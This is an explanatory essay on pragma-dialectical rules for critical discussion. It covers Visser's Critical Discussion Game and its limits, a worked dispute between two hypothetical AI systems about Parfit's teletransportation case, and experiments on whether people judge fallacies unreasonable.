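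Suppose Ruth argues that other nuclear powers would follow Britain's example, and Owen doubts that they would. Under Rule 7, they check whether her claim is among the starting points they accepted earlier. If it isn't, they can use a method they agreed on, such as looking it up in an encyclopaedia, or Ruth can defend the claim as a standpoint in a smaller discussion inside the main one. They can't look up what other nuclear powers would do, so she needs the smaller discussion. Owen can doubt her arguments there too, and her defence succeeds only if it eventually rests on something they both accept.

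Owen might instead accept the claim but doubt that it is a reason for Britain to disarm. Rule 8 covers this. If Ruth has spelled out all her reasoning and it depends on logical validity, they test it with the system of logic they chose at the outset. Otherwise they work out which argument scheme she is using, check that they had agreed to allow arguments of that kind, and put the scheme's critical questions to her. Ruth seems to be arguing from the good consequences of disarming, so Owen could ask whether it would have bad ones as well. The procedure requires him to ask, but he and Ruth still have to judge whether her answer is good enough, so a program that can run the logical test unaided would need help with the critical questions.

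Rule 9 defines conclusive defence and conclusive attack. Ruth has defended her standpoint conclusively if Owen has defeated neither her premises nor the link between them and the standpoint. Owen has attacked it conclusively if he has defeated the premises or the link in each argument she gave directly for it. He doesn't have to try every possible attack, and he may accept her first argument if it persuades him.

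Rule 14 requires Ruth to retract the standpoint if she has not defended it conclusively, and Owen to withdraw his doubt if she has. The rule also allows a discussion to end with neither of them having to change position, though Visser does not count this as resolving the difference of opinion.

Until then, Rules 10 to 12 let Owen question anything Ruth has not yet defended successfully, and let Ruth defend her arguments or withdraw one and try another. These rights alone would let them go on forever, so Rule 13 makes them take turns and forbids either of them to make the same move twice. Visser (2013), in *A formal account of complex argumentation in a critical discussion*, explains that Owen could otherwise keep alternating between doubting the premise and doubting the link without ever committing himself to anything. The ban prevents this, at least when he repeats his doubts in the same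 words. Rule 15 lets either party ask what the other means and requires the other to explain.

### How the Critical Discussion Game works

Visser and colleagues formalised part of this procedure as the Critical Discussion Game, a dialogue game of the kind Hamblin introduced. They wrote it in the Dialogue Game Description Language, a notation for writing the rules of such games precisely enough for a computer to run them. As far as they knew, theirs was the first program that could run any version of a critical discussion. Players took part through Arvina, a website in a set of linked argument tools called the Argument Web. Those tools could diagram arguments, store them and calculate which conclusions were acceptable on formal grounds, but none could detect or prevent fallacies.

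The game starts after Ruth and Owen have made their disagreement explicit, taken on their roles and agreed on some starting points. The three starting points in the example are that using nuclear weapons can't be morally justified, that Britain is a leading player in world politics, and that "it is good to promote non-proliferation".

The program keeps four lists, called stores, which both players can read. One contains the standpoint and another the starting points. Each player also has a commitment store, which lists what that player can be held to. Ruth's should begin with the starting points and the standpoint, and Owen's with only the starting points.

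The code printed in the paper swaps the two commitment stores. It puts "Britain should disarm" in the antagonist's store and leaves it out of the protagonist's, although the accompanying text describes the opposite. The text must be right, because an antagonist already committed to the standpoint would have no difference of opinion to resolve. Visser makes this point in *A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* (2014), which sets out an earlier version of the game.

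The text and the printed code also differ on Ruth's opening argument. According to the text, it adds the standpoint, her reason and the link between them to her store, but the code adds only the reason and the link. Together, the two mismatches mean that a computer running the printed excerpts would hold Owen to the claim he doubts but would not hold Ruth to the claim she is defending. These may only be misprints, since the paper prints excerpts and refers readers to the full code online. But anyone relying on a program's verdict should first compare its code with the rules it is meant to apply.

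Ruth has to make the first move, called Argue, which takes the form "My reason for *p* is *q*". She might give "it is good to promote non-proliferation" as her reason for "Britain should disarm". Owen then has three possible replies:

- AcceptArg accepts the reason and its link to the standpoint, and therefore the standpoint as well.
- DoubtProp questions the reason itself.
- DoubtJust questions whether the reason supports the standpoint.

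If Owen chooses DoubtProp, Ruth can check whether her reason is one of the starting points. It is, so he must either accept her argument or doubt the link. If he doubts the link, she can use an external procedure to test it. The game ends when Owen accepts the argument and the standpoint, or when Ruth retracts her argument and then the standpoint. Rule 14 also allows both of them to keep their positions, as happens at the end of many philosophical discussions, but the program leaves out this outcome.

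The result can depend heavily on the external procedure, which the game does not specify. For the earlier version, *A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* provisionally uses classical propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". With that logic and these starting points, Ruth cannot win if Owen doubts everything. Her reason has to be one of the three starting points, or it fails the first test. But in propositional logic, "it is good to promote non-proliferation" and "Britain should disarm" are two unconnected sentences, so her standpoint doesn't follow from that starting point. It doesn't follow from either of the other two either. She could make the argument valid by adding "if it is good to promote non-proliferation, Britain should disarm" to her reason. But Owen has never agreed to that, and she can't defend it because the game allows her only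 one argument.

Philosophers would often run into this problem, since the if-then premise is frequently the part they disagree about. The full procedure avoids it by allowing smaller discussions. In 2013 Visser sketched a version of the game in which a protagonist can support a doubted reason with a further reason, and the 2016 thesis ends with a version that handles several kinds of complex argument. The single-argument game does always end, and under the 2014 rules it lasts at most eight moves. In one of the longest games, Ruth argues, Owen doubts her reason, she shows that it is a starting point, and he doubts the link. The link then fails its test, he claims a successful attack, she retracts, and he claims victory.

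### Which fallacies the code blocks

Before allowing Ruth's opening argument, the program compares its claim and its reason with the stored standpoint. The claim must match the standpoint, so she can't switch to "Britain could disarm", which would be easier to defend. The same check would have stopped Bob from retreating from "very interesting" to "some interest" when he was defending Dundee. Ruth's reason must differ from the standpoint, so she can't argue that Britain should disarm because Britain should disarm.

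The check for circular argument tests only whether the two propositions are identical, so a paraphrase may get through. If Ruth gives "Britain ought to give up its weapons" as her reason, the program cannot detect the repetition. Whately's argument about freedom of speech would probably get through too, because its premise restates the conclusion in different words. Visser and colleagues acknowledge that circularity in real arguments can be hard to see. A paraphrase would not necessarily win Ruth the game, since Owen could doubt it and she would find that it wasn't a starting point. But this safeguard depends on Owen noticing the problem, because the program's check doesn't catch it.

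Matching exact propositions can also penalise a player who has done nothing wrong. If Ruth writes "The United Kingdom should disarm", the program may treat it as a different standpoint. If she writes "promoting non-proliferation is good", it may fail the test for a starting point even though Owen has accepted the same idea in other words. Owen could also get round the ban on repetition by rewording his doubt. Comparing meanings would work better, but someone would then have to decide when two sentences mean the same thing, and philosophers disagree about this in some of the most important cases. Some think "it violates a duty" gives a reason for thinking an act wrong, while others think it means the same as "it is wrong".

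When Ruth argues, the game records the link between her reason and her standpoint in her store, and also in Owen's if he accepts it, so neither can later deny having accepted this unexpressed premise. However, the program records only the minimal premise, "if it is good to promote non-proliferation, Britain should disarm". Van Eemeren and Garssen thought an analyst should usually attribute something more general, as they did with the critic of John Irving's novel. Here the general premise might be that any nuclear power should disarm if doing so promotes non-proliferation. Owen might want to test the general premise with a counterexample, as philosophers do, by asking about France, but Ruth's store does not contain that premise.

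The block on arguments from ignorance is more dependable, because the program can apply it without interpreting anything. When Ruth retracts her standpoint, the game ends and all other commitments stay the same. Owen has no move that would add "Britain should not disarm" to the result, so he can't present her failure as proof of the opposite view within the game, though he could still do so in conversation afterwards.

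Visser and colleagues also say that the game prevents the protagonist from silencing the antagonist with threats, because the antagonist can always doubt both the reason and the link. That protects Owen's right to reply, but it doesn't keep threats out. Ruth could give "you will lose your job if you disagree" as her reason for disarmament, and it would pass both opening checks because it differs from the standpoint. The program would still offer Owen all three replies, but he might be too frightened to choose either doubt.

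### What the game omits

In the game, Owen can doubt that Britain should disarm but can't argue that it should keep its weapons. Visser and colleagues point out that a mixed difference of opinion can always be broken down into simpler ones. Ruth and Owen could therefore play twice and exchange roles. They would still need a way to decide whose standpoint to test first, a problem that van Eemeren and Houtlosser tried to solve for ordinary disputes. The printed rules also don't connect commitments in one game to those in another, so Ruth could rely on a claim in the first game and doubt it in the second.

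The designers acknowledge that the game does not deal with straw men or with evading the burden of proof, because it has no opposed standpoints and no negative ones. Owen could hardly attack a straw man in this game, since he never has to describe Ruth's view in his own words. Because the program gives players no opportunity to describe the views they criticise, as real critics must, it can't help anyone decide whether a description is fair.

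The game also lacks argument schemes, so it can't deal properly with hasty generalisations, false analogies, appeals to popularity, or assuming that one event caused another because it happened first. These all concern whether a reason supports a standpoint, which the game leaves to the external procedure. Philosophers rely heavily on analogies, and a player could offer a very poor one without breaking any rule the program enforces.

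The program also assumes that the confrontation and opening stages have already taken place, so it doesn't cover a party who declares a subject taboo or falsely claims that something is a starting point. It leaves out clarification too. In the 2013 version, Visser explains that Rule 15 no longer applies because every move is already fully explicit. This works for a formal language, but much of a discussion about free will may consist of finding out what each party means by "free".

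Visser and colleagues add that they don't yet know how to include strategic manoeuvring in the game, that is, trying to win the audience while staying, or seeming to stay, within the rules. A personal attack, for example, can be reasonable, fallacious or somewhere in between, depending on what it answers, but the game has only legal and illegal moves.

The program also prevents fallacies rather than detecting them. Ruth and Owen cannot make certain bad moves because it doesn't offer them. It could not analyse a transcript of an ordinary conversation until someone had translated each remark into one of its moves, which requires the same judgement as the reconstruction described earlier. Visser and colleagues built the game for producing new arguments, but they hope it will eventually provide a basis for analysing existing ones.

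### A language model as a player

AI systems that argue with each other could avoid much of this translation by making their moves in the game from the start. The rules don't restrict who or what can play. *A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* says that people and artificial agents should both be able to play eventually, and leaves each player's beliefs and strategy out of the rules. Arvina already had artificial players, which took their standpoints and arguments from a database of analysed texts.

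A language model could take the place of one of these players and write its own reasons. On each turn, the program would list the legal moves, and the model would choose one and fill in any proposition it required. The program would then check the move and update the stores. A model playing Ruth could not respond to a doubt by changing the subject, because the program would not accept that as a move. It also could not quietly drop a commitment, because it would have to retract it openly. The program could check norms like these with little interpretation. It would also keep the record of what the model had said, so the model would not have to keep track of a long conversation itself.

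The content of the reasons would be as hard to check as before. A developer could ask another language model to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, or whether a reason supports a standpoint. That would fill some of the largest gaps in the game, but the judgments would depend on the model making them. They would meet the standard for a checkable norm only if independent judges agreed. Visser and colleagues report no trial of their game with human or artificial players, so their paper offers no evidence that the game improves anyone's arguments.

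The rules would also allow a model playing Owen to concede immediately. The antagonist has no duty to attack, so AcceptArg is always a legal reply to the opening argument. Two models could finish a game in three moves: one gives a poor reason for disarmament, the other accepts it, and the first maintains its standpoint. The program would record a successful defence and no violations, although neither model had tested the standpoint.

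## A worked dispute between two AI systems

The Critical Discussion Game prevents some fallacies because its rules don't include them as moves. Two AI systems that argue in ordinary prose can say anything, so a checker has to find the rule violations afterwards. Some violations are much harder to find than others, as an invented dispute about personal identity can show.

In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the traveller's brain and body, and radios the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy from new matter. The copy seems to remember the traveller's life up to the press of the button that started the scan. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller dies and a replica takes over.

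Trying the machine would not settle the question. As Parfit explains in *The Unimportance of Identity*, the person who woke up would be inclined to believe they were the traveller even if they were only a replica. Philosophers still disagree about the case.

### The argument and the objection

System A's standpoint is that the traveller survives, and system B doubts this without claiming the opposite. They agree on two starting points: gradually replacing a person's matter does not end that person, and the machine preserves the traveller's memory and character. A record keeper, which could be a person or a program, logs these as *Replacement* and *Preservation*, and logs A's standpoint as *Survival*.

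The log works like the commitment stores in the game, except that it also records whether a party asserts a claim or merely accepts it. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, distinguishes the two by burden of proof. Someone who asserts a claim must defend it if asked, while someone who accepts one only allows the other side to use it. In Krabbe's example, Peter is arguing that the fine skating weather will hold. He asks Olga to agree that the almanac is right and, when she does, asks her why she thinks so. His second question is out of order because she may have taken the almanac on trust.

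A argues, "The person who wakes up on Mars has the traveller's memory and character, so the traveller has survived." This relies on an unexpressed premise, which the record keeper logs as *Continuity*: whoever has the traveller's memory and character is the traveller. The argument is respectable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry, most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century have held that a person's survival consists in some psychological relation.

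| A's record | B's record | Rule at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts *Survival*, *Continuity*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | None broken |

B replies, "The machine could send the same information to a second receiver and make two copies. Both would have the traveller's memory and character, but the traveller can't be two people." Parfit attributes this kind of objection to Bernard Williams, who argued that identity can't consist in a relation that one person could have to two people. The record keeper logs B's claim as *Duplication*. B must defend it if asked, but still hasn't claimed that the traveller dies.

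| A's record | B's record | Rule at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts *Survival*, *Continuity*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Asserts *Duplication*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | None broken |

A could give a good answer by saying that the traveller survives as long as the machine makes only one copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the more common way for people with A's view to handle such cases. B could then borrow a variation on Parfit's story, in which scientists on Io, one of Jupiter's moons, make a second copy some time after the first has woken up on Mars. On A's amended view, the traveller would cease to exist at that moment, though nobody on Mars would notice any change. A would then have to explain how such a distant event could end someone's existence, and the discussion would make progress. Instead, A makes five bad moves in a row.

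### Five breaches by the protagonist

A says, "You obviously haven't read anything about personal identity, so I won't bother with that." This breaks the Freedom Rule, because A is trying to disqualify B from objecting instead of answering the objection. B never claimed to be well read, so A can't excuse the remark as a reply to a false claim of expertise. The remark changes neither system's record, so a checker that looked only at the records would miss the violation.

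| A's record | B's record | Rule at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts *Survival*, *Continuity*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Asserts *Duplication*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Freedom |

B repeats the objection, and A says, "Then prove that the traveller dies." This breaks the Obligation to Defend Rule, because A leaves its own claim undefended and demands a defence of a claim that is not in B's record. A could properly have asked B to defend *Duplication*, and B might have found that difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which anyone who is going to divide was two people all along, in the same place and thinking the same thoughts, and duplication only separates them.

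| A's record | B's record | Rule at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts *Survival*, *Continuity*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Asserts *Duplication*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Obligation to Defend |

Next, A says, "As I've been saying, what matters is preserved, and your two copies don't change that." But A had been defending *Survival*, which is a different claim. Parfit discusses a case in which surgeons divide a person's brain between two bodies. He thinks the best description is that neither of the resulting people is the original person, but he also thinks the original has little or nothing to regret. Someone can therefore accept A's new claim and reject *Survival*. The new claim is also much easier to defend against B, because two people may both have whatever was worth preserving in one person, even though one person can't be two people.

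The record keeper adds the new claim as *What Matters* and keeps *Survival*, because A has not taken it back. A must now defend both claims, although it spoke as if it had made only one.

It is less clear which rule A has broken. Bob's retreat over Dundee was the same kind of move, and van Eemeren and Houtlosser's account would put it under the Obligation to Defend Rule. Visser and colleagues call it an *ignoratio elenchi*, a fallacy that usually comes under the Relevance Rule. Van Eemeren and Garssen explain the Standpoint Rule as a safeguard against misrepresentation by either party, although the rule mentions only attacks. That explanation fits best, because A misreported its own standpoint. But three checkers could all catch the error and name three different rules, so anyone comparing their verdicts should first tell them how to classify this move.

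| A's record | B's record | Rule at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts *Survival*, *Continuity*, *What Matters*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Asserts *Duplication*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Standpoint |

B returns to the original argument and points out that it works only if having the traveller's memory and character makes someone the traveller. A replies, "I never said that it does." This is literally true, but A's argument needs the premise, so A has broken the Unexpressed Premise Rule. *Continuity* stays in the record. A may give it up openly, but Krabbe suggests that anyone who withdraws one premise of an argument should lose the whole argument. A would then be asserting *Survival* without support.

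A could more fairly have complained that *Continuity* is too crude a version of its premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an old woman who remembers her career as a lawyer but not the library fine she paid as a student, although she remembered the fine when she was a lawyer. If survival required direct memory, the old woman would be the lawyer, and the lawyer would be the student, but the old woman would not be the student. That is impossible, so many philosophers appeal instead to a chain of psychological connections. Many also require that there be only one copy.

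The record keeper has to choose among these versions. If it attributes the unrestricted premise to A, B's objection applies. If it adds "provided there is only one copy", it supplies the answer to B's objection that A failed to give.

| A's record | B's record | Rule at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts *Survival*, *Continuity*, *What Matters*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Asserts *Duplication*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Unexpressed Premise |

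A then says, "Since we agree that the copy is the same person, there's nothing left to argue about." B's record contains *Preservation* but not *Survival*, so this seems a simple breach of the Starting Point Rule.

However, "the same person" has two meanings. Parfit points out that two white billiard balls can be exactly alike without being one ball. People who say that a woman is no longer the same person since her accident mean that her character has changed, not that she has ceased to exist. B agreed that the copy has the traveller's character. If A means only that, B has accepted the claim, but much of the dispute remains and A has broken the Language Use Rule by exploiting an ambiguity. If A means that the copy is the traveller, A is still at fault, because B never agreed to that.

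| A's record | B's record | Rule at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts *Survival*, *Continuity*, *What Matters*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Asserts *Duplication*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Starting Point, or Language Use |

### An open retraction and a hasty conclusion

Eventually A says, "I can't answer the point about two copies, so I take back everything I've claimed." Bussière-Caraes, Sbardolini and colleagues treat retraction as an act in its own right, performed with phrases such as "I take that back" or "Scratch that". A states what it is retracting, so the record keeper knows exactly what to delete. According to Krabbe, someone who retracts the original standpoint loses that discussion but doesn't have to justify giving in.

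| A's record | B's record | Rule at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Asserts *Duplication*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | None broken |

B now says, "You couldn't show that the traveller survives, so the traveller dies." This is an argument from ignorance, which breaks the Concluding Rule. The record keeper logs *Death* as an assertion, and B takes on the burden of proof that A earlier tried to give it.

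B could have argued properly for *Death* in the way Parfit says Williams would. If the machine made two copies, neither would be the traveller. The traveller's relation to the first copy is the same whether or not the machine makes the second, so a single copy would not be the traveller either. It seems better to make B spell this argument out, because B's words refer only to A's failure. A charitable checker might still take B's "so" as shorthand for it, since B had already asserted *Duplication*.

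There may also be more than two possible answers. Parfit thinks that once we know what happens to the traveller's body and mind, whether the copy is the traveller is only a question about how to describe what happened. If he is right, refuting *Survival* would not establish *Death* as a further fact.

| A's record | B's record | Rule at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Asserts *Duplication*, *Death*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Concluding |

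Finally, A says, "Here is a new claim. Whether or not the traveller survives, what matters is preserved." A broke a rule when it made this claim earlier, but the claim is allowed now because A has given up *Survival* and B can see that the standpoint has changed. They can now start a new discussion about the new claim.

In that discussion, A could borrow Parfit's argument that the traveller's relation to each of two copies contains everything it would if there were only one. Parfit writes that "double survival is not the same as ordinary survival", but he thinks it is even less like death. B could reply with some drawbacks that Parfit admits. For example, both copies might want to write the same book, and the woman the traveller loves could not give each of them her undivided attention.

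| A's record | B's record | Rule at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts *What Matters*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | Asserts *Duplication*, *Death*; accepts *Replacement*, *Preservation* | None broken |

A lost the first discussion by openly retracting its standpoint, whereas changing it covertly would have let A appear to win. Krabbe thinks retraction should carry a small penalty, because nobody can build a case on claims that the other party keeps withdrawing. An organiser could require a system to retract its old standpoint before defending a new one. A checker would then only have to compare the standpoint A was defending with the one in the log. This comparison would also flag harmless paraphrases, but A could ask B to approve those.

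### How checkable each rule is

A checker can find some breaches by comparing the logged commitments. For others it also has to interpret what someone meant, and for a few it has to judge the philosophical question itself. Each rule below is graded by the hardest of these tasks needed to check its main part. The grades assume that both systems label every statement as an assertion, an acceptance, a doubt or a retraction, as an organiser could require. Without those labels, a checker would have to interpret each statement just to log it, and no rule would earn the easiest grade.

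With those labels, a checker can apply the Obligation to Defend Rule by finding each challenged assertion in the log and seeing whether its owner then argued for it, retracted it or did neither. The checker can also apply the Starting Point Rule from the log, because A may treat as agreed only what B has accepted. Suppose A had said, "You agreed that replacing all of a person's matter doesn't end them," when B had agreed only to *gradual* replacement. Parfit describes a range of operations, each of which replaces some percentage of a person's cells in one go, with teletransportation at the far end. B could accept slow replacement and not know what to say about replacing half the cells at once. Comparing A's claim with what B accepted would show that A had dropped the word "gradually", and B could then say whether it accepted the broader claim.

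The Validity Rule gets the same grade, because a program can test fully explicit reasoning by whatever logic the two systems chose. Under classical logic, the copy either is or isn't the traveller, but Parfit holds that in some cases it would be neither true nor false that the resulting person was him. Assuming classical logic without the systems' agreement would therefore have biased the test against Parfit's view.

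Applying the Freedom Rule takes interpretation, because it depends on how a remark affects the other party. Van Eemeren and Garssen note that an arguer can disguise a threat as friendly advice. They also say that some personal attacks are neither clearly sound nor clearly fallacious, even when it is clear how to interpret them. Context also matters. Asking whether a witness is reliable is proper in a criminal trial, but they think the same question would be inappropriate in an academic debate. Two checkers who read a remark the same way could therefore still disagree about whether it broke the rule.

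To apply the Standpoint Rule, a checker has to decide whether two sentences make the same claim, and the checker's philosophical views can affect that decision. A checker who thinks that identity is what matters in survival may expect *Survival* and *What Matters* to be either both true or both false, and so may see A's switch as only loose wording. Applying the Unexpressed Premise Rule takes interpretation because an argument seldom shows how general its missing premise is. For the Language Use Rule, a program can flag a repeated phrase such as "the same person", but somebody has to notice that its meaning has changed.

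None of the moves in this dispute clearly breaks the Relevance Rule. A would have broken it by arguing that the traveller survives because the machine is cheaper than a spaceship. A checker can usually recognise such a case by understanding the words, so applying the rule takes interpretation. It would take more than interpretation if checkers had to decide whether a reason really supports a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes views on which a person's survival has nothing to do with psychology, and a checker who held one of them could call A's original argument irrelevant. The checker would do better to count a reason as relevant if the two parties could sensibly dispute its link to the standpoint, and to test that link under the Argument Scheme Rule.

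That rule requires a judgement about personal identity. A treats shared memory and character as a sign that the copy is the traveller, and B raises the obvious critical question of whether a copy could share both without being the traveller. A checker can see whether A replied, but whether the single-copy reply is good enough depends on a principle that Parfit finds in Williams: whether a future person is me must not depend on what happens to anyone else. A checker who accepts the principle will reject the reply, and one who doesn't may accept it. The checker can't avoid the problem by waiting for a proof, since such reasons offer only an informal justification, according to *Argument schemes*, a paper on the pragma-dialectical approach.

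Part of the Concluding Rule is easy to check. B's leap to *Death* is visible in the log, because B's only support for it was A's retraction. The main part of the rule is much harder to check, because it depends on whether A's defence was conclusive. If A had given the single-copy reply and B had kept doubting, a checker would have had to judge the reply before calling B stubborn.

How accurately checkers make these judgements is a matter for experiment, and even a discussion with no breaches could end in a false conclusion.

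| Rule | What a checker needs | Where two competent checkers could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Interpretation of meaning | Whether "Have you read Williams?" is a put-down or a useful suggestion |
| 2. Obligation to Defend | Comparison of logged commitments | Whether "I don't see how the copy could be the traveller" is a doubt, as B labels it, or a denial |
| 3. Standpoint | Interpretation of meaning | Whether "what matters is preserved" is a new claim or a loose way of saying that the traveller survives |
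| 4. Relevance | Interpretation of meaning | Whether memory has any bearing on survival if people are simply living bodies |
| 5. Unexpressed Premise | Interpretation of meaning | Whether A's premise already includes "provided there is only one copy" |
| 6. Starting Point | Comparison of logged commitments | Whether accepting that character is preserved amounts to accepting "the same person" |
| 7. Validity | Comparison of logged commitments, using an agreed logic | How to put an argument into symbols, and which logic applies if the parties never chose one |
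| 8. Argument Scheme | Judgement about the subject | Whether a second copy on Io could end the existence of someone on Mars |
| 9. Concluding | Judgement about the subject, though a comparison catches B's leap to *Death* | Whether the single-copy reply is good enough that B must stop doubting |
| 10. Language Use | Interpretation of meaning | Whether "survive" has one meaning or two, and how much clarity is enough |

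## Experiments on whether people accept the rules

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst expected their rules to have conventional validity, meaning that the people arguing accept them. From 1996 to 2008, researchers at the University of Amsterdam ran about 50 small experiments on 24 types of fallacy to test whether ordinary people accept the rules. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels collected the results in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (2009).

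The researchers wrote short dialogues and asked people how reasonable the last remark was. They did not ask people whether they agreed with the ten rules, because they thought the abstract wording would be too theoretical. If people rated remarks that broke a rule as unreasonable, and similar remarks that broke none as reasonable, the researchers inferred that people were using norms compatible with the rules. Critics of the project have mostly attacked this indirect inference.

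### What the pupils read and how they rated it

The first experiment, described in *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), was about personal attacks. Ninety-two Dutch pupils aged about 16 or 17 each rated 48 dialogues on a scale from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), with 4 as the neutral point. In each dialogue, one speaker gave a standpoint and an argument, and the other replied. The reply broke the Freedom Rule in 36 of the dialogues. In one example, a speaker says that Fords drive better, and the other replies that the speaker knows nothing about cars. In another, a speaker recommends a company for strengthening the dykes, and the other replies that the company belongs to the recommender's father-in-law. In a third, a speaker advises someone to eat less chocolate, and the other replies that the adviser's own tummy is getting bigger.

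The other 12 replies were also personal but broke no rule. In one, a scientist claims to have always done honest research, and the other speaker answers that colleagues have twice caught the scientist tampering with results. This reply is fair because the scientist had made honesty the subject. To tell the two kinds of reply apart, the pupils had to notice which claim each attack was responding to.

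The experimenters did not define "reasonable" and told the pupils there were no right or wrong answers. They also told the pupils to assume that both speakers were telling the truth, because not knowing this had confused people in a trial run. The pupils rated the fallacious replies 3.75 on average and the sound ones 5.29.

Five more studies of the Freedom Rule applied the same design to threats, appeals to pity and declarations that a subject was taboo. *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002) reports that the pupils in every study rated the fallacies lower on average than the sound replies. Other experiments covered the Obligation to Defend, Argument Scheme and Concluding Rules. The means below are selected from the full list in van Eemeren and Garssen.

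| Move | Rule | Mean with a breach | Mean without a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Freedom | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Indirect threat | Freedom | 3.72 | 5.41 |
| Abusive personal attack | Freedom | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Personal attack on motives | Freedom | 3.89 | 5.29 |
| "You too" reply | Freedom | 4.45 | 5.29 |
| Declaring a standpoint taboo | Freedom | 2.79 | 5.14 |
| Shifting the burden of proof | Obligation to Defend | 2.37 | 4.51 |
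| Appeal to popularity | Argument Scheme | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Logical appeal to consequences | Argument Scheme | 3.92 | 4.39 |
| Argument from ignorance | Concluding | 2.56 | 5.56 |

Most of the gaps between mean ratings are large for a 7-point scale, and the raters had no training in argument. These gaps are better evidence than whether a mean falls below the neutral point of 4. Van Eemeren and Garssen treat every mean below 4 as a judgement of "unreasonable", which puts an attack on someone's motives, at 3.89, in the same class as a direct threat.

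Researchers repeated some of the experiments with new participants in the Netherlands, the UK, Germany, Spain and Indonesia. Two repetitions of the personal-attack study in Spain gave the same overall result, with average ratings of 3.54 for fallacies and 4.97 for sound replies. The researchers adapted the dialogues for Spain, for example by changing a Dutch disagreement about adding an egg to minced meat into one about putting more chorizo in the lentils.

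### Where people and the theory part ways

The "you too" reply is the only fallacy on the full list with an average rating above 4. The researchers suggest that people expect serious discussion partners to be fairly consistent in what they say and do. That expectation is sensible, but pragma-dialectics still treats the reply as a fallacy, because the adviser's belly has no bearing on whether the other person should eat less chocolate.

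The pupils' judgments varied with the setting of the dialogue. A third of the dialogues took place at home, a third in politics and a third among scientists. In the first study, the pupils judged "you too" replies and attacks on motives unreasonable only among scientists. Across the six Freedom Rule studies, the average rating for "you too" replies in the scientific setting was between 3.22 and 3.78. The researchers took the stricter judgments in this setting as support for the theory, since a scientific discussion is the closest of the three to a critical discussion. But they had told the pupils in the instructions that scientists were trying to resolve a difference of opinion and get nearer the truth, while politicians were trying to persuade. This may partly explain why the pupils were stricter about the scientific dialogues.

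The Spanish participants didn't follow this pattern. They judged fallacious attacks about as strictly in discussions at home (3.27) as in those among scientists (3.07), and they rated such attacks in politics 4.27, slightly on the reasonable side.

People also had trouble telling the logical appeal to consequences, a fallacy, from the sound *reductio ad absurdum*, which rejects a claim because it implies something false rather than something undesirable. The fallacy averaged 3.92 and the sound version 4.39, which was not a statistically significant difference. *The Extended Pragma-Dialectical Argumentation Theory Empirically Interpreted* (2010) explains that ordinary arguers seldom recognise the *reductio* as sound and hardly notice that the similar appeal to consequences is a fallacy. In a later summary, Van Eemeren and Garssen say that people distinguished fallacies from sound moves to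 a statistically significant degree, but they do not mention this exception.

This exception is important for philosophy, where the *reductio* is one of the most common forms of argument. Untrained people would judge poorly whether a philosopher had used it properly.

People were more lenient about evading the burden of proof when the standpoint already had a presumption in its favour. Ratings of evasion averaged 2.72 without a presumption and about 3.5 with one. This fits van Eemeren and Houtlosser's proposal about who should argue first, though under that proposal everyone still has a duty to defend their standpoint.

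### Were people rating manners?

Threats and insults are rude as well as fallacious. The pupils may have disliked the rudeness, in which case their ratings would be little evidence of whether they accept the Freedom Rule. The averages fit this explanation well, since the abusive attack is the rudest of the three personal attacks and scored lowest, while "you too" is the mildest and scored highest.

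The researchers replied that the sound remarks were rude too. Many opened with phrases such as "Do you really want us to believe you?" The sound remarks may still have seemed less rude overall, because a true accusation that answers a boast is easier to forgive than an unprovoked insult. The researchers also pointed out that pupils judged fallacies more harshly in science than in either of the other settings. Politics and science were both formal, so pupils who were reacting to rudeness should have treated them alike.

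In a follow-up, 24 respondents of the same age wrote down why they had judged some of the replies as they did. The researchers could classify 170 of the 288 answers. Of those 170, 86% concerned the quality of the argument, such as whether the reply was relevant, and 11% concerned politeness.

These figures count strongly against politeness as the main explanation, but they exclude 16 blank answers and 102 that fitted no category, such as "I have the strong feeling something is wrong but just can't say why." Of all 288 answers, about half gave a reason to do with the quality of the argument, and only 66 described something like a broken rule, for example that the speaker had ignored the standpoint and talked about the other person's interests.

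Politeness mattered more in Spain, where it made up 33% of the reasons the researchers could classify. For the domestic dialogues, the Spanish participants cited politeness about as often as the quality of the argument. These results suggest that people in both countries noticed bad arguing, but that politeness affected the ratings more in Spain.

The scientific dialogues had also contained a different mix of factual claims, value judgements and calls to action, and people might have been stricter about attacks on facts. The researchers ruled this out with a new study of 75 respondents. It balanced the three kinds of claim across the settings, and the kind of claim made no significant difference. In the half who rated only domestic and political dialogues, "you too" averaged 4.85, slightly above the 4.73 for sound replies.

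### What "reasonable" meant to them

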